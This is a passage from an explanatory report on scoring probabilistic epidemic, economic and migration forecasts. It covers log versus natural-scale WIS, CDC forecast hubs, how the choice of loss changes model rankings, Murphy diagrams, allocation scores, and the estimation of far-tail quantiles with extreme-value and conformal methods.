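The logarithmic scale penalizes underprediction more than an equal overprediction when the outcome is fixed, but less when the forecast is fixed. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 scores worse than a forecast of 150. If the forecast is 100, an outcome of 50 scores worse than an outcome of 150, even though the forecast was too high. In the three-quantile example, the surge to 150 now scores 0.26 and the lull at 60 scores 0.39, so the lull scores worse, whereas the surge scored worse on the natural scale.

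Bosse and colleagues tested the change on seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using forecasts made between March 2021 and December 2022 for 32 countries. On the natural scale, a large part of the total score came from forecasts that predicted further growth after cases had peaked. Forecasts that missed the start of a new wave added little, because numbers were still low. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to missed upswings and less to missed peaks.

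Taking logarithms also removed much of the influence of large countries. On the natural scale, when the hub's ensemble, a combination of its models, predicted ten times as many cases two weeks ahead, its WIS tended to be about 7.5 times as high. The average WIS across the data was 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths on that scale, so an average over both would have reflected almost only cases. After taking logarithms, the two averages were 0.27 and 0.23.

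The models mostly kept the same order within any single country and week. Their overall ranking changed noticeably because the two averages weighted countries and weeks differently, although the hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. The choice of constant affects the result when counts are small. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest places had the most influence. With a very large constant, the scores behaved as they do without the log transformation. A forecast whose intervals include zero can also receive a very large spread penalty, as the hub's simple baseline model did.

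Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale because they think predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalised more than predicting 2 when 4 occur. That is right if harm is proportional to the number of patients without a bed. The logarithmic scale makes more sense if a health authority uses forecasts to notice growth early, when counts are small but a delay would do a lot of harm. Neither paper derives its scale from measured costs, and Bosse and colleagues say that organisers should ask decision-makers what matters to them.

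### What the US hubs use in 2025 and 2026

CDC now coordinates both US hubs and has aligned their formats. Its *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* instructions and the corresponding influenza page, *FluSight 2025-2026*, set the following targets.

| | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | FluSight |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Weekly hospital admissions | Weekly hospital admissions |
| Other targets | Share of emergency visits | Share of emergency visits; direction and size of change; peak week; peak size |
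| Places | US, states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico | The same |
| Weeks | Previous week to three weeks ahead | The same |
| Period | All year | 15 October 2025 to 20 May 2026 |

The COVID-19 hub requires at least 23 quantiles, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. FluSight's files use the same sequence of levels, starting at 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Both hubs also accept sample trajectories, which are simulated paths over several weeks. Teams submit category probabilities for two of FluSight's extra targets, the peak week and the direction of change, so the WIS does not apply to those targets.

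The COVID-19 hub began accepting forecasts of emergency department visits in June 2025, and FluSight followed in October. Far fewer teams submit these than submit forecasts of hospital admissions. Twenty-nine groups contributed in February 2026 to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions* forecast (2026), and seven contributed in May to its *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026).

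The two hubs use the WIS on different scales. CDC's description of the COVID-19 hub shows the score on the natural scale, in hospital admissions. For influenza, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* took logarithms before scoring, to reduce the influence of large states, and left out national forecasts because of their size. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) also used the logarithmic scale for the hospital-admission seasons up to 2024/25. An error of 1,000 admissions in a large state can therefore dominate the COVID-19 hub's average score but barely affect the influenza hub's.

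The FluSight evaluation divides each model's WIS by that of a baseline that carries the latest count forward. It also reports how often the 50% and 95% intervals contained the outcome. CDC describes the division as a ratio of geometric means. If CDC takes those means over individual scores, the method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the scores, which Bosse and colleagues show is improper. In their example, the forecaster does best by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread is 1. *EpiFlow* describes a safer procedure, which first averages each model's scores and then takes a geometric mean of the ratios between models.

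### The case for a neutral score

A hub has many users, and some are harmed more by a forecast that is too low, others by one that is too high. CDC lists surge staffing, buying supplies and the timing of non-urgent operations among the uses of its forecasts. An understaffed hospital is harmed more by a low forecast, while a surgeon whose patients have waited for months worries more about a high one, which could lead to needless cancellations. In February 2026, CDC's ensemble forecast between 4,100 and 24,000 influenza admissions for the last week of the month. The hub has no obvious reason to favour one user's best number in that range over another's.

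Bracher and colleagues point out that the WIS stays proper with any non-negative weights on its intervals, and the same holds for weights on individual quantile levels. Giving the upper quantiles more weight would therefore not change which quantiles a forecaster should report, but it would rank models with good upper quantiles higher.

Organisers must put the extra weight on quantile levels, though, and not on the underprediction part of the score. If they multiply that part by nine, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their 0.9 quantile as the "median" and their 0.989 quantile as the "0.9 quantile". For the hospital's normal forecast, the reported "0.9 quantile" would then be 146 beds instead of 126. A bed planner who trusted the label would allow for the same costs twice.

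The neutral score's weakness is that nobody has shown that users' cost ratios are spread evenly around 1. If every user of a forecast were a hospital that feared shortages, 11 of the 23 levels would match no user's costs. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, looked for explicit links between how epidemiologists score forecasts and how health agencies use them, and found none in the studies they reviewed. They propose basing scores on particular decisions instead.

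The neutral score is still a reasonable default for a public hub, since the organisers would need evidence about their users to justify any other weighting. They could also publish the average pinball loss at each level beside the WIS. The bed planner could then compare models at level 0.9 and the surgeon at a lower level, and neither would have to accept the other's weighting of over- and under-prediction.

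## Does the choice of loss change which model comes out best?

The choice of loss can change which model comes out best whenever all the models are imperfect. One model may be best for a hospital manager who fears shortages and another for a manager who wants to avoid idle beds. Researchers have found such changes in rankings for epidemic, economic and migration forecasts, but several of their samples are too small to distinguish a real difference between models from luck.

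Suppose next week's demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the hospital has three models. The low model has a mean of 80 and the high model a mean of 120, both with the correct standard deviation. The wide model has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 40. The table shows each model's expected CRPS and the expected pinball loss from using its quantile.

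| Score | Low model | High model | Wide model | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, level 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Pinball, level 0.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Pinball, level 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| CRPS | 16.7 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

The low and high models tie at level 0.5 and on the CRPS. At level 0.9, the low model's quantile is 105.6 beds, which is 20 too few, and the high model's is 145.6, which is 20 too many. At the earlier costs of €900 per missing bed and €100 per idle bed, a shortage is nine times as expensive as a surplus of the same size, so the hospital would save about €1,400 a week by using the high model instead of the low one. At level 0.1, the low model does better.

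The wide model has the best CRPS of the three, but the bed planner should prefer the high model. The two models give the same quantile, 140 beds, at level 0.84, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 5.3. The high model is better at every ratio above that, and the wide model at every ratio below.

### When rankings can reverse

The true distribution has the lowest loss, or ties for the lowest, in every row. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) makes the general point that the optimal forecast ranks first for every decision, while the order of imperfect forecasts can depend on the decision.

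Forecasters rarely know the true distribution, so it is more useful to know when two ordinary forecasts will rank the same under different scores. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that this happens under three conditions: one forecaster knows everything the other knows, both models have the correct form, and neither model has parameter estimation error. The forecaster with the lower pinball loss at level τ then also does better under every other consistent score for that quantile. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

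Patton's result keeps the quantile level fixed, so it covers a subtler reversal than the one in the table. Pinball loss is one of the generalized piecewise linear losses, which apply an increasing function g to the forecast and the outcome. All these losses reward the same honest report, but they differ in how much weight they give to errors at different points on the scale.

In one simulation, Patton generated 10,000 days of stock returns and compared two forecasters. One knew how the average return changed from day to day but treated volatility as constant. The other knew how volatility changed but treated the average return as constant. For the 0.05 quantile, the forecaster who knew the volatility scored better under every loss that Patton tried. For the 0.25 quantile, the result depended on the power to which the loss raised the returns. The forecaster who knew the average return scored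 better for powers below about 1, and the other scored better for powers above that. Ordinary pinball loss uses a power of 1, so the two scored nearly the same under it.

Estimation error can have the same effect. In another simulation, Patton compared a crude rule, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, with a model of the correct form whose parameters were estimated from 100 observations. The crude rule did better under squared error. The ranking reversed under scores that are also consistent for the mean but give much more weight to extreme values.

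Patton found reversals in real inflation forecasts too. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which beat the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The order changed under scores that are consistent for the mean but penalise misses in one direction more heavily. Among individual professional forecasters, some pairs switched places and others kept their order across a range of scores.

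*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that if two forecasts always lie on the same side of the ideal quantile, and one is always closer to it, the closer one scores better under every consistent score for that quantile. A model centred on 130 would therefore score worse than the high model at every level. Two scores for the same quantile can rank a pair of forecasts differently only if the forecasts sometimes miss on opposite sides or if each is sometimes the closer one.

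### Murphy diagrams

A quantile has infinitely many consistent scores, so nobody can try them all. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* gets round this by proving that each one is a weighted sum of very simple scores, one for every threshold θ (theta). At level τ, the simple score is

- τ if the forecast is at or below θ and the outcome is above it;
- 1 − τ if the outcome is at or below θ and the forecast is above it;
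- 0 otherwise.

The cost-loss rule applies here too. A hospital with capacity θ prepares for an overflow if the forecast τ-quantile exceeds θ. It loses τ if an overflow occurs and it hasn't prepared, and 1 − τ if it prepares and no overflow occurs.

Adding up the simple scores with equal weight on every threshold gives the pinball loss. Other consistent scores weight the thresholds unequally, depending on how steeply g rises at each one. So if one model does at least as well as another at every threshold, it "dominates" the other and will do at least as well under every consistent score for that quantile. A Murphy diagram plots each model's average simple score against the threshold θ to show whether one curve stays below the other.

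The next table gives some points on the diagram for the low and high models at level 0.9.

| Threshold θ | Chance that demand exceeds θ | Low model | High model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 110 | 31% | 0.278 | 0.069 |
| 120 | 16% | 0.143 | 0.084 |
| 130 | 7% | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| 140 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 150 | 1% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The curves cross at 125.6, the true 0.9 quantile, so neither model is better at every threshold. The high model has the lower pinball loss because its advantage at lower thresholds is larger than its disadvantage at higher ones. But a hospital with 140 beds that only has to decide whether to prepare for an overflow would do better with the low model. At level 0.9, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of overflow is above 10%. The real chance is about 2%, yet a hospital using the high model would prepare every week.

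With real data, the diagram shows averages over past forecasts, which can change only at thresholds equal to one of the forecasts or outcomes, so analysts need to check only a finite number of points. They can also plot the difference between the two curves with a 95% confidence band, as *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* does for forecasts of wind speed at an energy centre. If the band excludes zero at a threshold, the difference there is unlikely to be due to chance. But the band applies to one threshold at a time, so across many thresholds it may exclude zero somewhere by chance.

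*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the method to expected shortfall, which it scores together with the matching quantile.

### Dividing scarce supplies between states

Some researchers start from a particular decision and derive the score from it. Gerding and colleagues consider an agency that must divide K units of a medical supply among several regions and wants to minimise the expected unmet need.

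Giving a region one more unit reduces its expected unmet need by the probability that its need exceeds its current share. If that probability is higher in one region than in another, moving a unit to the first region reduces total expected unmet need. At the best allocation the probabilities are equal, so every region receives the same quantile of its own forecast. The agency finds the quantile level at which these amounts add up to the total supply, K. The level therefore depends on how scarce the supply is, and nobody has to choose a cost ratio.

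The allocation score is the unmet need from a forecast's allocation, minus the unmet need that would remain with perfect foresight. For example, suppose the forecasts for two regions are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, and the agency has 10 units. The best allocation under these forecasts is 2 and 8. If the regions turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is 2 units short. With perfect foresight the agency would still have been 1 unit short, so the score is 1.

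Doubling both means in the forecast would leave the allocation and the allocation score unchanged. The allocation score therefore rewards correct proportions between regions even if the overall level is wrong, while the WIS would penalise the wrong level.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They imagined an agency with 15,000 units to divide among the 50 states and Washington DC, and assumed that each admission required one unit.

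The WIS and the allocation score ranked the models very differently for 3 January 2022, when hospitals admitted 19,581 patients. JHUAPL-Bucky came second of ten models on the WIS and eighth on the allocation score. CU-select came fourth on the WIS and first on the allocation score. Its forecasts were generally too low, but they were better at identifying which states would need the most. Following JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

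The averages over 13 weeks agree more closely. The table lists the nine models that submitted forecasts every week and an allocation proportional to each state's population.

| Model | Average allocation score | Rank on the WIS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 389 | 2 |
| Population shares | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 483 | 4 |
| CU-select | 502 | 3 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 1 |
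| COVIDhub-baseline | 594 | 5 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 7 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 8 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the two scores, which would be 1 if both put the models in the same order, is about 0.3 for 3 January and 0.8 for the 13-week averages. The rankings therefore disagree much less over a season than in a single week. An agency that chose its model by the WIS would have picked JHUAPL-SLPHospEns and left an average of 137 more people without supplies each time than with the hub's ensemble.

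The comparison with population shares may matter more to the agency than the ranking of the models. Only the hub's main ensemble did better than dividing the supplies by population, which requires no forecast. This result could not have been found with the WIS, because it can only score forecasts.

The exercise is hypothetical, and Gerding and colleagues point out a technical flaw in it. The teams submitted 23 quantiles for each state, so the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Teams might have submitted different quantiles if they had known about this procedure, so the score is improper when applied this way. A hub could avoid the problem by announcing the score in advance and asking teams to submit their allocations directly. The score also treats an unmet need as equally bad everywhere and does not account for fairness between states.

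### Preparing for a severe influenza season

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost-loss rule to influenza. At the start of each season, a health authority prepares for a severe one, for example with a vaccination campaign, if the forecast probability of a severe season exceeds C/L.

Their Value Score compares a model with a simple baseline, which always gives the share of past seasons that were severe. It is

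(baseline expense − model expense) / (baseline expense − perfect expense),

where each expense is an average over seasons and the perfect expense comes from preparing only before severe seasons. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as perfect foresight, and 0 means that it did no better than the baseline. Below 0, the authority would have spent less by ignoring the model.

Gerlee and colleagues calculated the Value Score for models from the FluSight challenge. They called a season severe if more than 6.6% of outpatient visits were for influenza-like illness in the peak week, and they averaged the score over cost-loss ratios (C/L) from 0.05 to 0.95. CU-BMA had the highest average, 0.47, followed by a model based only on past seasons, with 0.06. The other five individual models had negative averages, the lowest being −2.60 for CU-EAKFC-SIRS.

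The order is almost the reverse of the log score's at some points. The two best models on the log score both averaged −0.10, while CU-BMA was second to last of these models and the model based on past seasons was last.

These figures come from seven seasons, and only 2017/18 was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a probability of 0.545 and no other season more than 0.385, so an authority with C/L = 0.5 would have prepared only for the severe season. If CU-BMA had given 2017/18 a probability of 0.30, its average value would have fallen by more than half, from 0.47 to about 0.2.

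Very bad scores at a few cost-loss ratios can also outweigh good scores at all the others in the average, because the Value Score cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If one season in seven is severe, a model that never led the authority to prepare would score about −2.2 at C/L = 0.05. An authority that roughly knew its own ratio would learn more from the scores near that ratio than from the average.

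The study's mathematical result is more secure. When the outcome is normally distributed, the log score and the WIS give a normal forecast the same average penalty whether it is too high or too low by a given amount. Gerlee and colleagues prove that the authority's expense can still differ between the two forecasts. If they lead to different actions, the expense with the high forecast minus that with the low one is L × (C/L − p), where p is the true probability of the event.

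The low and high models from the start of this section illustrate the formula. If the hospital has 130 beds, the true chance of overflow is 6.7%. The high model's estimate is 31%, and the low model's is less than 1%. Suppose an overflow would cost €10 million. At C/L = 0.05, the hospital should prepare, and using the high model instead of the low one saves it about €170,000 on average. At C/L = 0.1, the hospital should not prepare, and using the high model costs it about €330,000 more on average. Overprediction can therefore be the more expensive mistake even when a missed surge costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

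### A score that stops counting large errors

Gerding and colleagues mention another version of the WIS that is meant to reflect how useful a forecast is, though its designers did not derive it from a decision. It divides the error by a threshold and caps the result at 1, on the grounds that a forecast is useless if its error exceeds the threshold. For hospital beds, the threshold might be the number of beds staff could add or remove before patients arrive.

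The result is easy to interpret, but the cap makes the score improper. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a forecaster believes that 60, 100 or 140 patients will come, with probabilities of 40%, 25% and 35%. Reporting the median, 100, gives a score of 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. Reporting 60 lowers the average to 0.60, so the forecaster does best by reporting the most likely value, even though the form asks for the median. The score's designers accept this and intend the score only for judging afterwards whether forecasts could have been useful. In a competition, teams would have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

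### Asylum applications in the European Union

The most extensive comparison comes from migration forecasting. In *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, Zens and Bijak (2026) argue that underestimating arrivals can lead to humanitarian bottlenecks and political crises, while overestimating them usually means paying for unused beds for a while. They therefore judged models by their upper quantiles as well as by the log score and the CRPS.

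They tested 57 versions of a model of monthly applications in the 27 member states. The versions differed in how many shared influences connected the countries and in how the size of the monthly shocks varied over time. Each version made 100 forecasts per country at each horizon from one to six months.

One of the two upper-tail scores is the pinball loss at level 0.95. The other sums the pinball loss over all levels from 0.90 to 0.999, so it does not depend on a single cost ratio. It resembles the part of the CRPS that comes from the highest quantiles.

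For forecasts one month ahead, the same version had both the best CRPS and the best loss at level 0.95 in only 7 of the 27 countries. The same version was best on both upper-tail scores in 16 countries, and on all four scores in just three: Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Slovenia. The best version also changed with the forecast horizon.

The loss also affected how much better the more complex models seemed. Zens and Bijak compared them with a simple benchmark that treated each country separately and assumed that shocks always had the same typical size. On average, the best version in each country reduced the CRPS by about 10%, the loss at level 0.95 by 25% and the broader upper-tail score by 23%. In France, the reductions were 35%, 62% and 62%. An agency that looked only at the CRPS might have decided against using the complex models.

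The size of the improvement is better evidence than which version ranked first. Many of the 57 versions are closely related, so the best and second-best may differ very little. At level 0.95, outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated model's forecast in only about five of 100 months, and those months have a large effect on the average loss. Zens and Bijak also picked the best version using the same months in which they measured its improvement, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in new data.

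### When the loss made little difference

Tests on COVID-19 forecasts show that asymmetric loss does not always change the conclusion. Coroneo and co-authors, writing on the economics site VoxEU, examined forecasts of US deaths by eight teams over 40 weeks, from June 2020 to March 2021. They used squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error and LINEX loss to compare each team, and two ensembles, with a simple curve fitted to the previous five weeks.

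The main findings were the same under all four losses. The simple curve did better one week ahead, the teams became more competitive at three and four weeks, and the ensembles were among the best forecasts. An asymmetric loss might have changed these results because most teams predicted too few deaths, especially in the second half of the period.

The study used the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard way to check whether one forecast's lower average loss could be due to chance. The test divides the average weekly difference between the two forecasts' losses by its standard error, allowing for the fact that errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar. The ordinary version is unreliable in small samples, so Coroneo and co-authors used a corrected one. Errors became more volatile in November 2020, so they also split the data in two, leaving only 20 weeks in each part.

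Twenty weeks is very little data for comparing models, particularly with asymmetric loss. Suppose the hospital compares the low and high models at level 0.9, where the high model's expected loss is 1.4 lower. The low model has the smaller loss in about two weeks out of three, by up to 4. In the remaining weeks, when demand is higher, its loss can be up to 36 larger. The weekly difference has a standard deviation of 9.4, so the hospital would need about 350 independent weeks, or nearly seven years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

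The broad conclusions from the COVID-19 results held under four losses. However, the tests compared each team only with the simple curve, so they do not show whether the teams would keep the same order under every loss.

Comparing two models under many losses also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If the models are equally good, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Tests of different losses on the same data are not independent, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

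Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed tests that cover a range of losses at once, including all the thresholds in a Murphy diagram. In their simulations, these tests worked well in samples of realistic size, while existing methods failed as the number of losses grew. *Robust Forecast Comparison* (2016) instead uses the whole distribution of forecast errors to test whether one model is better under every loss in a broad class.

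### Choosing the loss before seeing the results

Of the three models at the start of this section, the low model performs best at level 0.1, the wide model at 0.5 and the high model at 0.9. A supporter of any of them could therefore choose a loss that favours it. Only a dominated model has no such loss. If analysts choose the loss after seeing the outcomes, their claim that a model is "best for decision-makers" means little.

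Patton recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss will decide the ranking. Gneiting advises announcing either a loss or a summary to forecast, such as the mean or a quantile. Patton argues that naming only the summary is not enough when models are imperfect, because forecasters need to know the loss when they fit their models.

He illustrates this with an outcome equal to the square of a predictor plus random noise, where the predictor is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster wrongly fits a straight line. Under squared error, the best line has a slope of 2. Under two other scores, also consistent for the mean, the best slopes are 1 and 4, because the first score gives more weight to low forecasts and the second to high ones. No straight line fits the curve well everywhere, so the forecaster has to know where a good fit matters most.

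A single announced loss suits a hospital that commissions its own forecasts better than it suits a public hub. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that users' decisions may differ too much for any one score to serve them all. Some users, such as officials who inform the public about an outbreak, may be unable to express their aims as a loss. A hub could still announce several scores in advance, each based on a different decision, and publish all the results. The teams would then know what to aim for, and nobody could drop an inconvenient score later.

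Users rarely know their costs exactly, but they may not need to. For the bed planner, the high model is better than the wide one at any cost ratio above 5.3, so a planner who is sure only that the ratio lies between 7 and 12 can choose the high model. If the plausible range includes 5.3, the planner cannot be sure which model is better, but the two models lead to almost the same cost when the ratio is near 5.3.

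For users who cannot state their costs, Shahroudi and colleagues propose learning a score from past decisions. Their method adjusts the weights in a version of the CRPS until the scores match the profits or losses from those decisions, while keeping the score proper. This requires records of how decisions turned out, which few health agencies have for epidemic forecasts.

Zens and Bijak would rather ask the users directly, and they give an example where the answer is already public. The Dutch budget for asylum reception has to lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast distribution. A model's skill at the 95th percentile is therefore largely irrelevant to that budget, even if it matters a lot to the people who plan emergency shelter.

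## How is a quantile in the far tail estimated, and where does estimation fail?

Forecasters can estimate a quantile by choosing the model with the lowest average pinball loss on past data. This becomes less reliable further into the tail, because fewer past outcomes lie beyond the quantile. Forecasters can then assume a shape for the distribution, extrapolate from the largest outcomes, or correct the forecasts using past errors, but each method has weaknesses.

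### Fitting by average pinball loss

Suppose the hospital has 200 weeks of demand data and estimates the 0.99 quantile as the single number with the lowest average pinball loss over those weeks. If demand was above the number in two weeks and below it in 198, raising the number by one bed reduces the total loss by 2 × 0.99 for the two weeks above and increases it by 198 × 0.01 for the others. These amounts are equal, so any number between the second- and third-highest weekly demands minimises the loss.

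In quantile regression, the hospital would instead choose a and b in a formula such as a + b × (this week's admissions) to minimise the same average loss. Linear programming can find the exact minimum for a linear formula. Neural networks can use the same loss, but training adjusts their parameters in many small steps.

The hospital's single-number estimate would not change if the busiest week had been busier, as in the 25 scenarios. This protects the estimate against a recording error, but it also means that 198 of the 200 weeks show only that the quantile is probably above them.

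### The standard error

For a large number n of independent observations, the standard error of a sample quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where f(q) is the height of the probability density at the quantile. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, use this standard result to analyse how language models learn quantiles. The numerator is the standard error of the share of observations below the quantile, and dividing by the density converts it into beds.

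For 200 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 20, the numerator at the median is 0.035 and the density is 0.020, so the standard error is about 1.8 beds. At level 0.99, the numerator falls to 0.0070, but the density falls by a much larger factor, to 0.0013. The standard error is therefore about 5.3 beds, and the hospital would need nine times as much data to estimate this quantile as precisely as the median.

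Forecasting 5.3 beds too high or too low raises the expected pinball loss at level 0.99 by only 3–4%, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. This flatness also makes the minimum hard to locate.

The formula is also unreliable when very few observations lie in the tail. As a rule of thumb, *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) suggests dividing the expected number of tail observations by the number of coefficients in the model. If the result is below about 30, confidence intervals should be based on extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large and very small outcomes, rather than the usual normal approximation. At level 0.99, the hospital would need 3,000 weeks of data, or 58 years, to reach 30 with a single coefficient. In simulations in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), 90% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value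 too rarely at extreme quantiles, while the extreme-value intervals contained it close to 90% of the time.

Far-tail quantiles are even harder to estimate for epidemics because weekly values are not independent. Two hundred weeks include only about four winters, and a single bad winter could contain all the highest values.

### Crossing quantiles

A forecaster who fits each quantile level separately may get a 0.9 quantile that is below the 0.8 quantile. This is impossible for a real distribution, but separate fits don't prevent it. If the fitted quantiles are straight lines with different slopes, they always cross somewhere, often where data are scarce.

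The usual remedy for crossed quantiles is to sort the forecasts into ascending order. Swapping two crossed quantiles always reduces their total pinball loss by the difference between their levels times the difference between their values. If a model forecasts 130 patients for the 0.8 quantile and 124 for the 0.9 quantile, swapping them reduces the total loss by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, however many patients actually arrive.

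Zhu and colleagues compared sorting the predicted quantiles with a model that cannot produce crossings because it predicts only non-negative gaps between neighbouring quantiles. Sorting slightly reduced the average error and left the width of the 95% intervals unchanged, while predicting gaps doubled the width. Frequent crossings suggest that there is too little data to tell the quantile levels apart, a problem that sorting does not fix.

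### Assuming a shape for the distribution

A forecaster can instead fit a whole distribution and read the quantile from it, so that data from ordinary weeks help estimate the tail. In *Heads, Not Backbones*, He and Zhang (2026) tested how much the choice of distribution matters for monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023. They combined four neural-network architectures with three output heads, the final layers that turn a network's calculations into a forecast.

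The point head predicts one number, to which He and Zhang added a normal distribution based on past errors. The normal head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the mixture head predicts a weighted mixture of four normal distributions. They trained each model on data up to a certain date and tested it on later months, in five successive periods.

| Output head | Average improvement in CRPS | Pinball loss, level 0.05 | Pinball loss, level 0.01 |
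|---|---|---|---|
| Point | −0.1% | 46.9 | 15.0 |
| Normal | 1.2% | 44.7 | – |
| Mixture | 3.6% | 42.7 | 16.1 |

The improvements are measured against the TimesNet architecture with a point head. The pinball losses are for forecasts one month ahead, in hundredths of a percentage point. Changing the architecture changed the average CRPS by less than 1% with the point head, but had a larger effect with the other heads.

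The mixture reduced the pinball loss by 8.9% at level 0.05 but increased it by 7.2% at level 0.01, so a distribution that improves the forecast overall can still worsen it in the far tail. He and Zhang attribute the increase to the mixture's thin tails. Thin tails can't be the whole explanation, because the point head's forecasts also have normal tails. With TimesNet, the mixture seems to have made the tail too wide. It forecast an average loss of 14.0% in the worst 2.5% of months, compared with 9.8% for the point head.

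The mixture's benefit also depended on the data. It helped with daily share returns and with the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, where the single normal distribution did 24% worse than the baseline. It did not clearly help with the euro–dollar exchange rate or US Treasury yields.

When combined with the same kind of mixture, GARCH, an older volatility model, beat all the neural networks at forecasting one month ahead, improving on the baseline by 12.9%. Six months ahead, it was 50% worse than the baseline. He and Zhang attribute this to its longer forecasts settling at the long-run average. But the baseline forecasts barely vary either, so settling there should have given GARCH a similar score.

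### Extrapolating from the largest outcomes

At level 0.999, the forecast with the lowest average pinball loss over 200 weeks is the value from the busiest week on record. If the weeks are independent, that value is below the true quantile 82% of the time. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that any guarantee about a region without data needs extra assumptions. Flexible models such as neural networks make very few assumptions, so their forecasts in such a region can be arbitrary.

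Extreme-value theory supplies a fairly mild assumption. For most common distributions, the excesses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape γ (gamma), which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with an upper limit. If u is the quantile at level τ₀, a higher quantile is approximately

u + (σ/γ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1].

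When γ is zero, this becomes u + σ × ln((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)).

Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at its 0.9 quantile, 125.6 patients, and that when weekly demand exceeds the threshold, it does so by 9.5 patients on average, as it would if demand were normally distributed. The table shows the estimates for three shapes, with the scale chosen for each so that the average excess is 9.5.

| Shape γ | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile |
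|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 146.6 | 159.8 |
| 0 | 147.4 | 169.2 |
| 0.2 | 147.8 | 182.9 |
| True normal distribution | 146.5 | 161.8 |

The shape parameter γ hardly affects the estimate at level 0.99, but at 0.999 the estimates differ by 23 beds. Only about 20 of the 200 weeks lie above the threshold, so the standard error of γ is about 0.2, and the hospital could not confidently rule out any of the three values of γ.

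Lowering the threshold would give more weeks of data to fit and so a more precise estimate, but the generalised Pareto approximation becomes less accurate closer to the middle of the distribution. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

### Conformal correction

Conformal correction adjusts a finished forecast using its errors on data held out from fitting. Suppose the hospital has a model for its 0.9 quantile and 99 held-out weeks. It subtracts the forecast from the outcome in each week, sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is +6, the hospital adds six beds to every future forecast.

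If next week is exchangeable with the held-out weeks, meaning that the order of the weeks carries no information, next week's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The corrected forecast therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough. This holds for any distribution, even if the model is poor.

The guarantee has three important limits:

- Exchangeability fails if a new variant or a change in admission policy makes next week different from the past.
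- The 90% is an average over all possible sets of held-out weeks. With 99 weeks, the coverage for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.
- It is also an average over all kinds of week. Forecasts could be high enough in every summer week and too low in most weeks of an epidemic.

The number of held-out observations, n, also limits how extreme the level can be. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the correction becomes infinite when the permitted failure rate is below 1/(n + 1). The hospital therefore needs at least 99 held-out weeks at level 0.99 and at least 999 at level 0.999. With exactly 99 weeks at level 0.99, the correction is the largest held-out error.

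Pasche and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest errors, which gives a finite correction. Because this can underestimate the quantile in small samples, they also propose a more cautious version that uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. They applied the method to one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, where the standard correction was either uninformative or covered too few outcomes. The hospital could reach 99% coverage overall by taking the upper end of a 99.5% confidence interval for the 0.995 quantile of the errors, since 0.995 × 0.995 is about 0.99. However, this guarantee depends on the confidence interval being right, so it again requires an assumption about the tail.

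### Correcting one model or combining several

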